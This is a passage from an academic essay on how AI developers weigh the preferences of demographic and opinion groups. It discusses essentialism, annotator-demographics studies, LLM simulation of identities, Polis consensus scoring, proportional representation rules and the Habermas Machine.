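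A developer can apply a minimum standard without dividing people into non-overlapping groups. A Black woman can be included in the checks for women, for Black people and for Black women, because the checks don't divide a fixed amount of weight among the groups. In the first example, the developer could check both religions and both regions. Under X, the smaller religion would fail any minimum above 0.3, while both regions would average 0.75.

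The developer still has to decide which groups to check, and long lists produce false alarms. If a model's true accuracy were exactly 0.7 for all 2,592 groups, about 130 would fail the optimist's test by chance. Himmelreich and colleagues say their method needs further work to handle many overlapping groups. A minimum standard also can't settle a disagreement between groups that all meet it.

### People whom the list leaves out

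Any list of groups can omit someone. Kong discusses what happens when Sasha Costanza-Chock, who is nonbinary, goes through an airport body scanner. The operator has to press a button for male or female, and either choice is likely to set off an alarm. If the system has no nonbinary category, nobody can check whether its false alarm rate is fair to nonbinary people.

An "Other" category can combine people who don't belong to a common group. In an earlier version of the safety study, *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), the category had seven members, of whom one had chosen that label, two had preferred not to state their ethnicity, and four were Middle Eastern or North African. The researchers merged them to protect their anonymity, which was reasonable, but giving "Other" an equal vote would not represent any particular group.

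Bosnia and Herzegovina's constitution names three groups, Bosniacs, Croats and Serbs, and gives each one member of a three-person presidency and five seats in the House of Peoples, the upper chamber of parliament. About half the population is Bosniac and about 15% is Croat, so a Croat has more than three times the weight of a Bosniac in these bodies. The arrangement was part of the agreement that ended the Bosnian war in 1995.

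In Bosnia and Herzegovina, people who didn't identify as Bosniac, Croat or Serb couldn't stand for the presidency or the House of Peoples (Strasbourg Observers, 2025). This excluded Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish. In *Sejdić and Finci v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against these restrictions.

In a later case, a voter, Slaven Kovačević, complained that the ethnic and territorial rules had prevented him from voting in 2022 for the candidates who best matched his politics, whatever their ethnicity. A Chamber of the court ruled in his favour in 2023, but the Grand Chamber declared his application inadmissible on 25 June 2025. According to the court registry's summary of *Kovačević v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2025), applicants had to show a sufficiently direct link between the rules and harm to themselves as voters, and his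 complaint amounted to an abstract criticism of the law. FENA's *European Court of Human Rights publishes written judgment in the Kovačević case* (2025) reports that the court also found he had abused the right to bring an application.

The Grand Chamber therefore didn't decide whether the rules discriminate against voters, and it didn't reverse the 2009 judgment about candidates. Before the court published its reasons, law professor Joseph Marko warned in Verfassungsblog's *A Fallen Curtain and Open Questions* (2025) that the decision might in effect overrule its earlier judgments against ethnic quotas. A reply on the same site argued that the case failed because of the applicant's standing, and the published reasons support that reading.

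Adding a fourth group for everyone else would let people like Sejdić and Finci take part. But this group is about 4% of Bosnia's population, so if every group had an equal vote, each of its members would have more than twelve times the weight of a Bosniac. It would also combine Roma, Jews and people who reject ethnic labels, and they may want quite different things.

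## Do fixed categories misdescribe the people in them?

A group of "everyone else" obviously combines people who want different things, but so do groups with familiar names, such as Croats, Muslims or women. Critics of group-based politics often accuse it of *essentialism*, which means treating the members of a category as alike in some fixed way that defines them. They use the word for three separate complaints:

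- People in a category are less alike than its name suggests.
- The category is less real than people think.
- Official use of the category makes it more rigid.

A rule that gives every group one vote can be open to one of these complaints and not to the others.

### From groupism to the Medusa syndrome

In *Ethnicity without Groups* (2004), the sociologist Rogers Brubaker uses the term *groupism* for treating ethnic groups as clearly bounded, uniform blocks that act and have interests. He accepts that ethnicity matters, but thinks that how far people feel and act as a group varies over time, so researchers should investigate it rather than assume it. In the Romanian city of Cluj, for example, nationalist politicians kept up a loud conflict between Romanians and Hungarians while most residents took little part.

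The economist Amartya Sen objects to reducing people to one identity. In *Identity and Violence* (2006), he argues that everyone belongs to many categories at once and has to decide how much each matters in a given situation. A woman may be a Muslim, a doctor and a feminist, and a government that deals with her only as a Muslim has decided for her how much each of these matters.

In *The Ethics of Identity* (2005), the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah worries that official recognition can fix an identity in place. He calls this danger the Medusa syndrome, after the monster whose gaze turned people to stone. If a government supports a group based on one description of it, people who don't fit that description may be pressured to conform. Nancy Fraser makes a similar point in "Rethinking Recognition" (2000). She uses the term *reification* for identity politics that presents a group's culture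 as a single thing and hides the struggles among members over who may speak for it. She would instead ask whether institutions prevent some people from taking part in social life as equals. Marriage laws that exclude same-sex couples do this, and we can recognize that without describing what gay people are like.

### Groups without a shared nature

Young had already tried to describe a social group without assuming that its members are alike. "Gender as Seriality" (1994) borrows Jean-Paul Sartre's idea of a *series*, such as the people waiting at a bus stop. They all depend on the same bus and timetable, but they may have nothing else in common and may not speak to one another. If the bus doesn't come, they may start to complain together and become a group in a fuller sense. Young thinks women are a series because social structures such as the division of labour between the sexes place them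 in similar positions. Women may accept or fight the expectations that come with their position, but they all have to deal with them.

Kuchem (2020), in *Young, Gilbert, and Social Groups*, criticizes the concept of a group in Young's theory of oppression. He argues that her approach creates arbitrary and inconsistent categories, essentializes some groups and doesn't take pluralism seriously enough. He prefers the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's account, in which people form a group when they are jointly committed to something, such as going for a walk together, and can therefore speak of themselves as "we".

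The idea of a series answers the charge of essentialism fairly well, since it makes no claim about what members think or value. It answers the charge of arbitrariness less well, because many social structures place people in similar positions and a developer would still have to choose among them. Gilbert's account avoids both problems for a choir or a trade union, whose members have made a joint commitment. But people with impaired vision haven't made one, and an assistant can still serve them all badly. A developer who recognized only groups in Gilbert's sense would leave out many of the people whom group votes are supposed to help.

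In "What's Wrong with Essentialism?" (2010), Anne Phillips distinguishes four things that people criticize as essentialism. The first is attributing a characteristic to everyone in a category, and the second is treating that characteristic as natural when society has produced it. The third is speaking of a category, such as women, as if it were a single political actor. The fourth is policing the category, so that someone who questions its supposedly defining features no longer counts as a real member. She thinks the problem is sometimes one of degree, since nobody can discuss society without generalizing, but we can avoid telling people they aren't proper members of their own group.

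Tariq Modood, who has written mainly about British Muslims, replies that a group doesn't need an essence to be real. He thinks members of a religious or ethnic group, like members of a family, can resemble one another in various ways without sharing any one feature. Kymlicka has asked whether the charge of essentialism fits actual multicultural policies or only some of the theories behind them. A police force that lets Sikh officers wear turbans, for instance, doesn't assume that all Sikhs want to, and a Sikh who doesn't wear one loses nothing.

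A group vote is harder to defend in this way. An exemption affects only people who choose to use it, but the equal-group rule requires everyone to be in a category, and that category determines how much each person counts.

### Which complaints apply to equal votes for groups?

The equal-group mean averages each member's own rewards, so it doesn't require members of a group to be alike. In the 80/20 example, if 8 of group B's 20 members disagree with the other 12, those 8 still have as much weight as 32 members of group A.

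Depending on the reason, giving a group extra weight can still mean assuming that its members are alike. If group B gets extra weight because its language is under threat, members who don't speak the language get the same extra weight as those who do. It would be more accurate to give the weight directly to speakers, and more accurate still to ask each person what is at stake for them.

Some methods, such as a majority vote within each group or MaxMin-RLHF's single reward model per group, replace members' answers with one answer for the group. These methods are more clearly at fault because they misdescribe dissenters no matter how much weight each group gets.

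Whether the equal-group rule treats categories as too real depends on why someone adopts it. A post office can use postal districts without believing they exist in nature, and a developer can use ethnic categories the same way, perhaps to check how well a model works for different people. But someone who claims that groups are entitled to equal votes can't treat the list of groups as just a convenience, because splitting one group into two would double its members' combined votes.

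The worry about rigid categories applies directly to giving each group one vote, because each new member reduces the influence of the others. If one more person joins B, B's total weight stays at one half, so each member's weight falls from 0.025 to about 0.024. If the newcomer disagrees with the others, she also moves B's average away from what they want. Members who care about the result therefore have a reason to argue that she doesn't really belong, which is the policing that Phillips describes.

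This effect may be weak. Few people know how a developer weights its training data, and probably few would rethink their identity because of it. The danger would be greater if organizations certified who belongs to a group and negotiated with the developer on the group's behalf.

### How well do demographics predict a person's judgments?

Researchers can measure how similar the members of a category are, at least in some of their judgments. Most of this research is about *annotators*, people who label texts as toxic, polite or unsafe. If members of a group were very similar, knowing an annotator's group should make her labels easier to predict.

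*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 111,780 toxicity ratings by 5,002 people in the United States. The basic system used one language model for everyone, plus a final layer for each person trained on that person's ratings. Other versions added layers shared by people of the same gender, age band, education or sexual orientation. As a control, the study also tried random groups of similar sizes. The table gives each system's macro-F1, an accuracy score out of 100 that weights toxic and non-toxic labels equally.

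| Annotators | No groups | Real groups | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.00 | 67.66 | 67.63 |
| Women | 62.23 | 62.25 | 62.41 |
| Aged 25 to 34 | 66.72 | 66.63 | 66.92 |
| Aged 35 to 44 | 64.50 | 64.94 | 65.24 |

No difference between the systems was statistically significant, for these groups or any others. But the basic system had already learned from each person's own ratings, which may reflect any information their age or gender would have added. Orlikowski and colleagues accept that group attributes can still help with a first guess about someone whose past ratings are unknown.

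*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) combined five datasets in which 2,614 people in the United States gave 147,297 ratings of how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive various texts were. The researchers trained Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to predict each rating from the text alone or from the text together with the annotator's age, gender, race and education. When they tested it on annotators who hadn't appeared in the training data, the four attributes made almost no difference.

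The attributes helped a little when the model predicted new ratings by people it had already seen, but an ID number for each annotator helped much more. The gain came mostly from annotators with a unique combination of attributes. For example, only one person in the intimacy data was a Pacific Islander man aged 45 to 49 with no education beyond high school. His attributes worked like an ID number, so the model could learn his personal rating habits. For common combinations, such as young white women with college degrees, the attributes did not consistently help.

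Not all the evidence agrees. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Eve Fleisig and colleagues in which demographics improved predictions and ID numbers made them worse. By contrast, *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites an analysis of eight datasets by Naihao Deng and colleagues, which found that attributes such as age, gender, income, education and political leaning explained only a limited part of the differences between annotators.

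A description of a person's values may be a better guide to their views than their demographics. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had a language model read some of a person's ratings and write a short description of the values behind them, called a *value profile*. They then measured how much the profile improved a second model's predictions of the person's other ratings. In the four largest of their six datasets, the profiles kept more than 70% of the useful information in the ratings they summarized. Demographics usually gave a small improvement that wasn't statistically significant.

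The exception was OpinionQA, a survey of political and social opinions in the United States, where demographics predicted answers better than the profiles did. This was mainly because the demographics included political affiliation. Political affiliation is already close to a statement of a person's views, so this result doesn't suggest that age or ethnicity would do as well.

Sorensen and colleagues also sorted people into clusters with similar value profiles. In the opinion survey, one cluster consisted almost entirely of conservatives and another mostly of liberals. For safety ratings of chatbot conversations, just two clusters kept 60% of the useful information. People in one were highly tolerant of offensive language, while people in the other reacted strongly to it. When the researchers used four clusters, each drew almost evenly from the demographic groups.

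A value profile can also misdescribe someone, because a language model infers it from the person's ratings, and several sets of values may explain the same ratings. Sorensen and colleagues suggest letting people correct their own profiles, which they could hardly do with a group average.

### Agreement within groups and between them

Groups can differ on average even when membership is a poor guide to what any one member thinks. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of an equally large group call an answer unsafe. Someone who guesses each person's view from that person's group will be right only 60% of the time, and group membership accounts for 4% of the variation in answers. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, warns against the *ecological fallacy*, which is inferring what an individual thinks from their group's average.

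This helps reconcile the weak predictions with studies that do find group differences. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) links polarized ratings of toxicity and hate speech to annotators' ethnicity in all but one of the datasets it examines for this link. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) measures the association between annotators' politics and how they label election-related posts using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1, and finds values between 0.06 and 0.27. For a yes-or-no label, the square of V is the share of the variation that the groups account for, so even the strongest association explains only about 7%.

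In the conversation about a "lynching tree", the gap between Black and white raters is important, but a developer who assumed that everyone in each group held its majority view would be wrong about 16 of the 48 people.

Comparisons between countries raise the same question on a larger scale. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) analysed ratings by 4,309 people in 21 countries of how offensive social media posts were. Its measure of agreement is 1 when people agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. The last column is the ratio Rastogi and colleagues used to measure cohesion.

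| Region | Agreement within | Agreement with others | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.142 | 0.104 | 1.361 |
| North America | 0.143 | 0.110 | 1.307 |
| Western Europe | 0.135 | 0.111 | 1.222 |
| Arab culture | 0.133 | 0.113 | 1.174 |
| Latin America | 0.129 | 0.112 | 1.152 |
| Oceania | 0.118 | 0.103 | 1.145 |
| Indian cultural sphere | 0.103 | 0.099 | 1.043 |
| Sinosphere | 0.087 | 0.087 | 1.002 |

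The first six ratios are significantly above 1, so region does make a difference. But agreement is low in every region. Two North Americans disagreed about 86% as often as they would by chance, and a North American and someone from another region about 89% as often. Most of the disagreement would remain if each region were considered separately.

The last two rows are relevant to the fear that India and China would outvote everyone else if each person counted equally. When rating offensiveness, people within the Indian cultural sphere agreed with one another hardly more than with outsiders, and the same was true within the Sinosphere, so neither region formed a bloc. This is only limited reassurance, because offensiveness is one narrow topic and each region covers more than one country. Careless ratings would also lower agreement, so the figures don't measure differences in values alone.

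Prabhakaran and colleagues applied the same measure to safety ratings from the United States. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (*DICES Dataset*, 2023) had collected these from 123 people recruited in roughly equal numbers from combinations of age and ethnicity. All rated the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The researchers later dropped 19 raters for poor work.

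Among the remaining 104 raters, no age group or gender agreed significantly more with each other than with outsiders, and Latine raters were the only ethnic group that did. When raters were grouped by both ethnicity and gender, white men scored 0.218 for agreement among themselves and 0.173 with others, partly because they chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe". The nine Asian women scored 0.073 among themselves and 0.134 with others, so they tended to agree more with outsiders than with each other, and their average would be a poor guide to what any one of them thinks.

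For the larger DICES collection, the models of Homan and colleagues attribute about 28% of the variation in ratings to a set of factors that includes race, gender, age and education, but also the phase of the project in which a rating was collected. Phase was associated with the largest differences, and the last phase used a new set of conversations. The 28% therefore partly reflects what people were rating and isn't an estimate of how much demographics explain.

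### When a language model plays the members

A developer who lacks answers from a small group could have a language model produce them, as *Demographic Pluralism* does. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) compared such answers with those of real people. They recruited 3,200 participants in the United States and studied 16 identities, such as Black women, nonbinary people and people with impaired vision. They told four language models to speak from the perspective of each identity, and collected 100 answers from each model for each combination of identity and question.

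The models *flattened* the groups, meaning that their answers varied less than the members' own, for nearly every model, identity and measure of variety. When the researchers sorted the answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-4 typically covered only three. Making GPT-4's output more random didn't fix this, because the text became incoherent before its meaning varied as much as people's answers did. When asked what life is like for nonbinary people, the models often described the same difficulty with others ignoring their pronouns, while one human participant explained that he uses both "he" and "they".

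Wang and colleagues also asked people to answer as if they belonged to a group they weren't in, so they could test whether a model sounded more like members or like outsiders imitating them. They applied six measures of similarity to four models, giving 24 comparisons for each identity. When the question was what it is like to have that identity in American society, the models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' in 18 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 for nonbinary people, and 23 for white people, the highest number for any identity. GPT-4, when asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, mentioned not being able to see the crowds at the border.

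The paper attributes these problems to how developers train the models. Online text rarely identifies its author's background, so a phrase such as "a blind person" often comes from sighted people writing about blind people. Training also rewards the most likely answer, which discourages less common views within a group. The experiments used models from the summer of 2023, so the numbers may not hold for current ones. Misportrayal didn't appear in tasks such as rating toxicity, where the identity in the prompt made little difference to the answers.

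When a category misdescribes its members, giving groups equal votes makes the problem worse. Suppose a simulation puts group B's average reward 0.2 too low. In the 80/20 population, this lowers the person-level mean by 0.04 but the equal-group mean by 0.10. Developers are also most likely to lack real answers from small groups, which gain the most weight under this rule.

Some developers prompt a model to answer as members of different demographic groups only to get a wider range of answers, for example when testing a product. Wang and colleagues found that prompts with randomly chosen personal details, personality types or star signs produced at least as much variety as demographic ones. The demographic prompts also produced stereotypes. When told to answer as a Black woman, GPT-4 opened some answers with "Hey girl!", and as a white man with "Hey buddy".

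### Shared disadvantage without shared opinions

Demographics predict individual ratings only weakly, which is a good reason not to let a group's average stand in for its members, but it is less clear how far this finding extends beyond the tasks researchers have tested. Most of the annotators lived in the United States, and most of the texts weren't about the annotators' own groups. Both studies by Orlikowski and colleagues cite earlier work that found larger group differences when the content concerned the group, as when LGBTQ people rated homophobic comments. A developer therefore can't assume that demographics will be equally weak predictors of people's views on how a model should discuss a particular religion or describe a disability.

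The evidence also doesn't refute a claim based on shared disadvantage. Suppose two groups are the same size, and rewards within each group have a standard deviation of 0.2. An assistant often misunderstands one group's dialect, which lowers each member's reward by 0.1. Group membership then accounts for only about 6% of the variation in rewards, and the members may disagree about everything else. Fixing the fault would still make every member better off. They share a problem, like the people at Young's bus stop, even if they share no point of view. Aroyo and colleagues similarly treat demographics as stand-ins for social experiences that are hard to measure directly.

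Someone who wants equal votes for groups because their members suffer the same disadvantage can therefore accept all the findings about prediction. But she must show that the disadvantage exists and that extra votes would reduce it. In the dialect example, better speech data would reduce it more. Even if group membership predicted people's values well, that would not establish a right to equal votes. Political affiliation predicts people's answers to an opinion survey well, but that is no reason to give a party with 5% support as much weight as a party with 50%.

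## Can minorities be protected without a fixed list of groups?

A developer who distrusts official categories can still protect outnumbered people. One way is to identify groups from people's answers and require agreement across those groups. Another is to give any large enough set of people who agree a share of the outcome. A third is to count only individuals and give priority to those who fare badly.

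### Agreement across opinion groups

Polis is an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. Its software places people who vote alike near one another on a two-dimensional map. It then sorts them into clusters called opinion groups, without anyone having to state a religion or ethnicity.

*Group-aware consensus* (GAC) scores a statement by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement:

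GAC = product over groups of P(agree | group)

Suppose the votes produce one group with 80% of the participants and another with 20%.

| Statement | Larger group agrees | Smaller group agrees | GAC | Headcount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 60% | 0.57 | 88% |
| Second | 75% | 80% | 0.60 | 76% |

Group-aware consensus is an equal-group rule that uses opinion clusters in place of official categories. Each group has equal weight whatever its size, so if agreement falls by a tenth of its level in either group, the score falls by a tenth. The rule ranks statements in the same order as the geometric mean of the group averages, so it also includes inequality aversion between groups. The second statement wins only because the rule has both features. The two statements tie at 77.5% under a plain average over groups, which has no inequality aversion, and the first wins by 0.87 to 0.76 under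 a geometric mean with population weights, which doesn't treat groups equally.

*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) uses max-min instead, scoring each statement by the lower of two groups' agreement rates. It found no significant link between a statement's ambiguity and its score in four Polis datasets, though we might expect such rules to reward vague statements that each side can read in its own way.

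Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, used group-aware consensus to train a language model. In 2023, they asked 1,002 US adults to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant or offensive statements, which left 275, and Polis's clustering method found two opinion groups. They then took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in the constitution (a list of written principles) that the AI company Anthropic was already using. The effective threshold was a score of 0.723.

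With two groups, a statement can reach 0.723 only if at least 72.3% of each group agrees with it. If the smaller group had 20 of 100 participants, six of them could keep a statement out by not agreeing with it, even if the other 94 did. This gives a minority a strong veto but no power to add a statement by itself. The veto may not have changed much in this case, because the participants mostly agreed with one another and half of the statements scored 0.70 or more.

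The two opinion groups need not match any disadvantaged group. The researchers couldn't balance the sample by race with the survey company's tools, and they chose not to break down votes by demographics, partly for privacy. Suppose a tenth of each opinion group is disabled, and all of them reject a statement that everyone else accepts. Agreement is then 90% in both groups, so the statement passes easily with a score of 0.81.

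The finished model showed less social bias than a model trained on Anthropic's constitution in all nine categories of a standard test. The difference was relatively large for disability, probably because participants had proposed principles about accessibility. But Huang and colleagues didn't train a third model on the statements with the most support overall, so we can't tell whether counting opinion groups contributed to the improvement.

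### Do the clusters stay the same?

The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups*, a guide from the developers of Polis, accepts that there is no one right way to detect opinion groups. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, studied 119 Polis conversations and found that the clusters partly reflect choices in the software. The software looks for two to five groups, so it will divide participants even if they are better described as one group. It also starts each update from the previous clusters, so the result depends on how the conversation developed. When Gelauff recomputed the number of groups from the final votes, it matched the reported number in only 70 of 112 conversations. The recomputed number isn't necessarily more accurate, but the difference can affect which statements win.

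Suppose the software splits the larger group in the example into two, with the same rates of agreement in each half. The first statement now scores 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.54, and the second scores 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.45. The first statement wins, although nobody has changed a vote. So even when clusters replace official categories, whoever draws the groups can still affect the result.

It also isn't clear which clusters should have equal power. *Bridging Systems* (2023) lists as an open question how to distinguish deep political divides from harmless ones, such as the one between librarians and people who like fishing. Group-aware consensus would give groups the same power to block a statement whichever kind of divide separates them.

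### A claim for any large enough group

*Justified representation* doesn't require anyone to find clusters. Suppose 1,000 people choose 20 principles for a model. An equal division would give every 50 people one principle. So whenever at least 50 people all support the same principle, the final list must include a principle that at least one of them supports. For n people and k principles, the threshold is n/k. Any 50 people can qualify, so the unit is the person, and a group's claim grows with its size.

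That guarantee is weak, because a list can satisfy it by pleasing just one of the 50. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) proposes a stronger version for lists of statements that summarize people's opinions. *Balanced justified representation* matches each person to one statement, with the same number of people for each statement. A list fails if there are 50 people who would all rate another statement at or above a certain level but all rate their assigned statement below it.

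Fish and colleagues prove that a simple procedure satisfies this condition:

1. Find the statement and the 50 people for which the lowest rating among those 50 is as high as possible.
2. Add the statement to the list and set those 50 people aside.
3. Repeat with the remaining 950 people, and continue until there are 20 statements.

The proof assumes that a language model can write the best statement for any set of people and predict everyone's ratings perfectly. When tested, GPT-4o's rating predictions were off by an average of 0.93 on a seven-point scale. The researchers then tried the procedure on abortion policy, using the opinions of 100 US residents to produce five statements. They matched a second sample of 100 people to the statements, 20 to each. Of these, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one gave a rating below "well". The result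 is encouraging, but participants were judging a description of their own view, not a decision that everyone would have to live with.

The balance condition makes the space an opinion gets depend on how many people hold it. A follow-up with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), considers a list with one statement for a position and one against it. Without the balance condition, such a list can be acceptable even when one side is much larger, although it gives both opinions equal space. Under the condition, a minority of 200 among the 1,000 people is large enough to claim four of the 20 principles if its members agree.

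A proportional list still doesn't settle what a model should do when its principles conflict. If the model should discuss a subject according to four principles but not according to sixteen others, someone has to decide which take priority. Huang and colleagues left such trade-offs to the model. A proportional list also includes a principle for any 50 people who agree, even if they want the model to demean a religion. Group-aware consensus would normally exclude that principle because other people reject it, but a developer who uses a proportional list has to protect rights separately.

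### A share of many decisions

Proportionality can also apply to a series of decisions. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2024) studies rules for doing this. If 20% of voters agree on every question, at least 20% of the decisions must be ones they approve of. Under a stronger version, if 20% of voters agree on half of the questions, they must approve of at least 10% of the decisions. Nobody has to identify these voters in advance. Chandak and colleagues present this as a possible answer to Feffer and colleagues' complaint that averaging gives majorities too much influence.

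But the guarantee counts every decision a group approves, including undisputed ones. Suppose a majority of 80 and a minority of 20 face 100 questions and agree about 50 of them. Those 50 decisions already exceed the 20 that the guarantee requires for the minority, so the majority can win all 50 disputes without violating it. Plain averaging can do better for a minority. In Feffer and colleagues' model, a 20% minority wins 15.6% of the disputes when the groups disagree about half of all questions.

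An assistant also has to answer questions as they arrive. Of the three voting methods Chandak and colleagues recommend, only Sequential Phragmén works when the number of decisions isn't known in advance. Under the guarantee they prove for it, a decision counts as a success for a group if any one member approves of the outcome. In one of their examples, two of the four voters could both get outcomes they approve of in four of eight decisions, but a sequence that gives each of them only two still satisfies the guarantee.

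Chandak and colleagues tested their methods on the Moral Machine data about self-driving cars. They trained a separate model to predict the judgments of people in each country, and gave each model one vote per dilemma. For comparison, they trained a single model on equal numbers of responses from all countries. Voting led to much fairer outcomes than the single model, unless the countries already had very similar preferences. This suggests that proportional methods can protect outvoted countries. But the experiment didn't test a rule that counts people, because every country had equal weight regardless of its population.

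*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies proportionality to a single question by making the model's answer random. Its method, *population-proportional alignment*, groups people by their first choice. If 20% of people rank an answer first, the model should ideally give that answer 20% of the time. Ordinary RLHF, without the usual penalty for straying from the starting model, would always choose the more popular of two answers, even if people split 51 to 49. Population-proportional alignment again counts people rather than groups, and a minority's influence is proportional to its size.

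The method needs no group labels, because it estimates the size of each group from pairwise comparisons. But the comparisons don't always contain enough information to determine those sizes. Suppose half the population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair then splits fifty-fifty, as it would if all six possible rankings were equally common. Yet nobody in the first population puts B first, while a third of people in the second do. Kim and colleagues therefore work with the whole range of group sizes that fits the data. Their guarantee also ignores second choices, so it doesn't protect B in the first population, even if B is a compromise that everyone could accept.

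Random answers may be fine for recommending films, but not for deciding whether to help with something dangerous. If a model helps with a dangerous request one time in five, someone who asks ten times has an 89% chance of getting help at least once.

### Did the Habermas Machine favour minorities?

The Habermas Machine is an AI system from Google DeepMind that helps a small group, usually five people, write a joint statement on a political question. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested it with more than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom. Like Bakker and colleagues' earlier system, the machine drafts statements from the members' written opinions and predicts what each member will think of them. It then holds a simulated election in which every member has an equal vote. Members rank the leading drafts and criticize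 the winner, and the machine uses their criticisms to write new drafts.

To measure the influence of minorities, the researchers used a text encoder to place opinions and statements on a scale from disagreement to agreement with a proposal. They then estimated the weight of the less popular side in each joint statement. That side made up 29% of the group on average, and its weight was 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 (standard error 0.03) in the revised ones. At 0.36, each minority member had about 1.4 times the influence of a majority member.

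Minorities therefore got more than their share of influence after the critiques, although everyone had an equal vote. The researchers explain this by saying that the first statement appeals to the majority, so the minority has more to criticize. Participants preferred the revised statement about two thirds of the time, so the minority's extra influence doesn't seem to have reduced general support. The weights are approximate, however, because the scale matched people's stated positions only moderately well (a correlation of 0.64).

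Influence on the wording also didn't stop opinions from moving towards the majority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%. "Minority" here means the people who held the less popular view on one question, not a social group or a persistent minority.

In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues object that the 0.36 is only an average. The Habermas Machine chooses statements by the Schulze method, a voting rule that lets even a slight majority override a minority. They propose a rule based on the *proportional veto core*, which limits what a majority can impose. Under this rule, a statement can't win if 30% of participants all prefer the same 70% of possible statements to it. More generally, a coalition can block a statement if its share of the participants and the share of possible statements that all its members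 prefer add up to at least 100%.

Suppose a language model writes 99 neutral statements for every one that insults a minority, and a slight majority of participants prefers the insult. The Schulze method would select the insult. Under the proportional veto, the insulted people can block it even if they are only 1% of participants, because they prefer the other 99% of statements. But if half of the model's statements were insults, the minority would need to be half of the participants to block them. The veto counts individuals, so no one has to list the groups, but a minority's power depends on which model writes the statements.

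In *A Fair Habermas Machine Should Account for Unequal Stakes*, Spang and Coeckelbergh call for a different change, close to Brighouse and Fleurbaey's principle that people with more at stake should have more power.

### Inequality aversion between individuals

The simplest alternative is to use the person-level rule and lower its exponent p. Suppose a majority of 80 and a minority of 20 disagree on every one of 100 questions, and a person's reward is the share of questions that go her way. If the minority wins a share x, its members have a reward of x and everyone else has 1 − x. For p below 1, the person-level power mean is highest when

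x / (1 − x) = (0.2 / 0.8)^(1/(1 − p))

| Exponent p | Share of decisions the minority wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 6% |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 20% |
| −1 | 33% |
| Max-min | 50% |

Every person has the same weight in all five rows. A developer can change one number to give the minority no influence, influence in proportion to its size, or as much influence as the majority. The developer doesn't need to know who belongs to the minority.

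One of Chandak and colleagues' methods, Proportional Approval Voting, works in nearly the same way as the geometric mean. For each person, it counts the first chosen decision they approve of as 1, the second as 1/2, the third as 1/3 and so on, and it picks the set of decisions with the highest total across everyone. Each person's score grows roughly like the logarithm of the number of chosen decisions they approve of, and maximizing the geometric mean also maximizes a sum of logarithms. A rule that counts only individuals can therefore guarantee groups a proportional share.

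Inequality aversion between individuals doesn't rely on clusters, which can change, or on a minimum group size. Unlike MaxMin-RLHF, it doesn't require the developer to choose a number of groups. It also takes into account low rewards that averages over broad groups hide, as in the example of Black and white men and women.

The result depends on what the developer includes in people's rewards. If the two groups agree on 50 of the 100 questions, everyone's reward is at least 0.5. The geometric mean and p = −1 then give the minority none of the 50 disputed questions, while max-min still gives it half. If the developer counts only the disputed questions, the geometric mean again gives the minority a fifth of them. So the developer no longer needs a list of groups, but still has to decide which questions count towards a person's reward.

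Strong inequality aversion also makes errors about individuals more serious. Suppose 100 people have a reward of 0.7, and the reward model mistakenly gives one more person 0.01. With p = −1, this error lowers the combined score for all 101 people from 0.70 to 0.42. The developer might then change the model for everybody to fix a problem that doesn't exist. A milder exponent, or more data about people with very low estimates, would reduce this risk.

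### What a rule without categories can miss

Thresholds can leave out small minorities. If 40 of 1,000 people are blind, they don't reach the 50 needed to claim one of 20 principles. A list of 50 principles would lower the threshold to 20 people, but some groups would still be too small.

A larger minority can also fall short of the threshold if its members don't agree on a remedy. Suppose an assistant often misunderstands 90 speakers of a dialect. Thirty want it to ask more questions, thirty want it to answer in standard English, and thirty want it to learn the dialect. None of the three groups reaches 50, although all 90 people have the same problem. Inequality aversion between individuals doesn't require them to agree, as long as their low rewards show up in the data.

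The data may not show who is badly off. Suppose a reward model is trained mainly on data from speakers of standard English, and estimates that everyone has a reward of 0.7 when dialect speakers really have 0.4. Even max-min would not prioritize the dialect speakers, because their estimated reward is the same as everyone else's. To discover the error, the developer needs to identify some dialect speakers, ask them directly and compare their answers with the estimates, which requires a category at least for checking.

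Even perfect estimates would leave out how people came to be badly off. Imagine two people who each have a reward of 0.5. A developer used recordings of the first person's language without permission and has ignored her community's complaints about errors for years. The second person finds the assistant's jokes annoying. An inequality-averse rule gives a small gain for either person the same priority, but the developer may owe the first a remedy that it doesn't owe the second.
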